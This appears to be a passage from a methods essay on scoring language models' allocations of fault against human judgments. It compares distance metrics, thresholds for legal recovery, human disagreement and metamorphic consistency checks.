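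Contested cases are worth keeping, even though dropping them would make the answer key tidier, because models and people seem to differ most on them. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 51,776 human verdicts on 1,618 Reddit dilemmas and had models judge each dilemma as many times as people had. They then compared the percentage of "acceptable" verdicts from people and models. For the GPT models, the difference was about 25 percentage points on average and 34 points on the dilemmas that divided people most evenly. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports a similar pattern when models decide who should receive a scarce resource.

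Part of that pattern comes from how the gap is measured. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would be off by at most 10 points where at least 90 percent of people agreed, but by 40 to 50 points where only 50 to 60 percent did. The growing gap is therefore weak evidence that models judge hard cases badly, and better evidence that they give one answer where people give several. A test that left out the cases where people disagree could not detect this.

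A large majority can also be wrong. If most people blame a cyclist more when he is a courier than when he is a doctor, a model that shares the prejudice will score well. Researchers can check for this by giving people versions of a case that differ only in a fact that shouldn't matter. If the shares of blame people assign change between versions, researchers should score that case separately and not treat people's answers as correct. This only works for prejudices that researchers think to look for.

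### Scoring one answer

Suppose people on average assign 45 percent of the blame in a case to the victim, 40 percent to the first defendant and 15 percent to the second. One model answers 52/33/15 and another answers 38/47/15. Four measures describe these answers in different ways.

- **Mean absolute error** is the average gap between the model's share and the key's, over all the parties.
- **Total variation distance** is half the sum of those gaps. It equals the number of points of fault that would have to move from one party to another to turn the answer into the key.
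- **Rank correlation**, as in SAB-Bench, compares only the order of the parties.
- **Threshold error** records whether the model and the key fall on different sides of a legal threshold. Over many cases, it is the percentage in which they do.

The first answer has gaps of 7, 7 and 0 points, so its mean absolute error is 14 ÷ 3, or 4.7 points, and its total variation distance is 14 ÷ 2, or 7 points. The second answer has gaps of the same size. In the table, the victim has lost $100,000, the law bars recovery at 50 percent, and both defendants can pay.

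| Measure | 52/33/15 | 38/47/15 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 4.7 points | 4.7 points |
| Total variation distance | 7 points | 7 points |
| Rank correlation | 1 | 0.5 |
| Victim recovers ($55,000 under the key) | $0 | $62,000 |
| Threshold error | Yes | No |

The two answers score equally well by distance, but the first costs the victim the entire $55,000, and the second makes the first defendant the party most at fault. A test that accepted "everyone is at fault" would mark both models correct despite these errors.

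Total variation distance is a better summary than mean absolute error when cases have different numbers of parties. If the case also included a passenger to whom everyone gave 0 percent, the mean absolute error would fall from 4.7 to 3.5 points even though neither model had judged better, while the total variation distance would still be 7. *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) uses the same formula to measure how far two annotators disagree, so a researcher can compare models and people on the same scale.

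Rank correlation is a crude measure with so few parties. With three parties and no ties, it can only be 1, 0.5, -0.5 or -1. Swapping the parties at 45 and 40 percent lowers it as much as swapping those at 40 and 15, although the second mistake is much worse.

Requiring shares to add up to 100 creates another difficulty. *A critical comparison of handling zeros in high-dimensional compositional count data* (2026) explains that in such data, which statisticians call compositional, an increase in one part necessarily affects the others. Statisticians therefore often compare the ratios between parts. The usual measure is the Aitchison distance, which is the straight-line distance between two sets of shares after a logarithmic transformation.

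The Aitchison distance is sensitive to small shares. The answers 52/33/15 and 50/42/8 both have a total variation distance of 7 from the key, but 50/42/8 nearly halves the second defendant's share. Its Aitchison distance from the key is 0.58, compared with 0.24 for 52/33/15. *A Jensen-Shannon divergence based k-NN algorithm for missing value imputation* (2026) points out that the measure can't handle zeros directly, which is a problem in a test of fault because 0 percent is often the right answer.

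The Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the shares, is a good compromise. It accepts zeros and still puts 50/42/8 further from the key than 52/33/15 (0.079 against 0.054). *A new class of α-transformations for the spatial analysis of Compositional Data* (2021) scores predicted shares by both Hellinger and total variation distance. Total variation is easier to explain, so it could be the main score, with Hellinger as a check on errors in small shares.

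### False precision

A test that treats single answers of 48 and 52 percent differently is mostly measuring noise, because hardly anyone can tell a victim who was 48 percent at fault from one who was 52 percent at fault. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) explains that people usually treat multiples of five as approximations, while a number like 52 implies precision. A person who answers 50 may mean "about half", and a model's answer of 52 may be based on no better information.

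The facts of a case also seem to be a better guide to ranking the parties by blame than to setting each party's exact share, as the jurors' answers in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* suggested. An exact number can even be a sign that someone was aiming for it, as with the juror who raised the company's share from 10 percent to exactly 51.

A single answer within the tolerance band should therefore pass, whether it is 52 or 38. But small errors can be informative when many of them are in the same direction. Suppose a model gives the victim more fault than the average person does in 30 of 40 cases. If it were equally likely to err in either direction, a result at least that lopsided would occur less than once in 400 tests. This method doesn't require any single case to be accurate to within two points.

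Rounding is a particular problem at the share of fault where a victim can no longer recover damages. If someone means "about half" and answers 50, the victim would recover nothing in Georgia but could still recover damages in Texas. To avoid relying on that number alone, the researcher can also ask whether the victim was less at fault than everyone else combined, equally at fault or more at fault. People can answer this without choosing between 49 and 51. If a model's answer contradicts the shares it assigned, it should be scored as an error even when those shares fall within the tolerance band.

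### Scoring against a spread of answers

A hypothetical average blame split of 45/40/15 could come from people who nearly agree with each other, most of whom agree with that split, or from people so sharply divided that none of them do.

| Answer | People in the close group | People in the split group |
|---|---|---|
| 45/40/15 | 6 | 0 |
| 50/35/15 | 2 | 0 |
| 40/45/15 | 2 | 0 |
| 70/15/15 | 0 | 5 |
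| 20/65/15 | 0 | 5 |

In the worked example, the model's answer of 52/33/15 would bar the victim from recovering. Eight of the ten people in the close group would allow recovery, as would half of the split group. A threshold error can be scored as the proportion of people on the other side, which is 0.8 for the close group and 0.5 for the split one, rather than as a yes or no. Order errors can be scored the same way. Putting the first defendant above the victim contradicts eight people in the close group but only five in the split group.

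Distances can also account for disagreement among people. In the close group, the model's answer of 52/33/15 is on average 7 points of total variation from each person's answer, while two people's answers are typically 3.6 points apart. The model's answer is therefore about twice as far from people's answers as those are from one another. In the split group, the model's answer is 25 points from people's answers on average, but those are 28 points from one another, so the model's answer is no more unusual than theirs.

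Comparing a whole set of model answers with a set of human ones requires a distance between distributions. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes the Wasserstein distance as the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves. For fault shares, the distance between two answers can be their total variation distance. For example, a model that gives 45/40/15 every time has the same average as one that alternates evenly between 70/15/15 and 20/65/15, but the Wasserstein distance between them is 25 percentage points.

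| Model | Error of its average answer | Wasserstein distance, close group | Wasserstein distance, split group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 45/40/15 | 0 | 2 points | 25 points |
| Alternates between the two extremes | 0 | 23 points | 0 |

Scoring only the average would give both models full marks for both groups. *AcuityBench* (2026), a medical test that compares models' answers with the spread of doctors' ratings, notes that Jensen-Shannon divergence, another common measure, ignores the order of the categories. If nobody gave the victim 50 or 90 percent, that measure would give the same score to a model that always answered 50 and one that always answered 90. After research found that cross-entropy, which also ignores order, behaved counterintuitively, Leonardelli and colleagues replaced it with distances including Wasserstein.

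The right score depends on what the model is for. If it gives its own opinion, it is fair to compare its answer with the range of human answers. If it is supposed to predict how a jury pool would divide, the Wasserstein distance is appropriate. A test can include both by asking the model how it would divide the blame and then, in another session, how it thinks a hundred people would answer.

A score for how closely a model's distribution matches people's doesn't replace the threshold error, even when the match is perfect. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that such scores don't measure the quality of the decisions that follow.

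### Checks that need no answer key

A test can find some errors without human judgments. Software engineers use metamorphic testing when they don't know a program's correct output. They change the input in a way that should leave the output unchanged or change it predictably, as *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) explains. Asking from both sides of a quarrel, removing a party and revealing the payments are already checks of this kind. The table adds four more, for a model that first assigns 70 percent of the blame to driver A, 20 percent to the woman and 10 percent to driver B.

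| Change to the accident | What should happen | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Driver A was watching the road, not a phone | A's share falls | A stays at 70 |
| The text introduces B first, or gives everyone a different name | No share changes | B rises to 20 |
| A man was waiting at a nearby bus stop | He gets 0 and no other share changes | He gets 5 |
| Two companies under the same manager ran the van, instead of B alone | Their shares total 10 | They get 10 each |

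The first check comes closest to testing moral reasoning because it shows whether carelessness affects the answer. A model that agrees with people about the original cases may still fail it. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that agreeing with people about a basic scenario and responding as people do when the context changes were partly separate abilities.

The fixed total complicates this check because if A's share drops to 60, the others must gain 10 points between them, although neither behaved any worse. The blame ratings from 0 to 20 avoid this problem, so A's rating should fall while the woman's and B's stay the same. If the woman's rating also rises, the model is blaming her more because A did less wrong.

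Presentation order is worth checking because it often affects models' answers. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that models had difficulty answering consistently when researchers reversed the answer options. On one task, Jev chose the option that prevented more harm 99.6 percent of the time in one order and 65.6 percent in the other. Xiang and colleagues averaged their results over both orders, which removes the bias from the average, but reporting each order separately would also show how large the bias was.

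*LGMT* (2026) applies renaming to formal logic, replacing every occurrence of a name with a new one. The conclusion should stay the same because the argument hasn't changed. Names in an accident report can also suggest a person's sex or ethnicity. If the shares of blame change only when the suggested sex or ethnicity changes, that suggests bias rather than general instability.

Adding a bystander resembles a standard check for multiple-choice questions, which is to add an irrelevant option. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) lists this among the changes that should not affect the answer. The bystander must have had no duty to help and no way of helping, or a share above 0 could be reasonable. Adding someone who might be at fault, however, could reasonably reduce the other parties' shares. For example, in the experiments in *Human Attribution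 of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), people saw an AI system's developer as a strong cause of the harm and attributed less of it to the human user as a result.

The last check detects models that base blame on the number of parties. With three parties, a model that starts with equal shares gives the van's operator 33 percent. If two companies operate the van, they get 25 percent each, or 50 percent together. The companies in the test need to share one manager and one decision to double-park, because if each had its own chance to move the van, there would be two failures to blame instead of one.

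Courts have faced similar divisions. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Georgia's courts treat an employer and employee as "a single tortfeasor", or one wrongdoer. However, the check applies only to shares. If both companies are fully to blame for the decision, each can receive a separate rating as high as B's.

Like the removal check, all four need to be compared with how much the model's answers vary when the case stays the same. The researcher can measure this as the typical total variation distance between two answers to the original case.

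A model can pass these checks and still judge wrongly. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) separates whether a verdict stays the same when the order changes from whether it holds when a user slants the story or whether it matches a reference answer. A model that divides fault equally in every case will pass the checks on order and names but fail the other three. A model that adds 15 points to every victim's share could pass every check except the comparison with people's answers. If people made the same mistake, that comparison wouldn't reveal it either.
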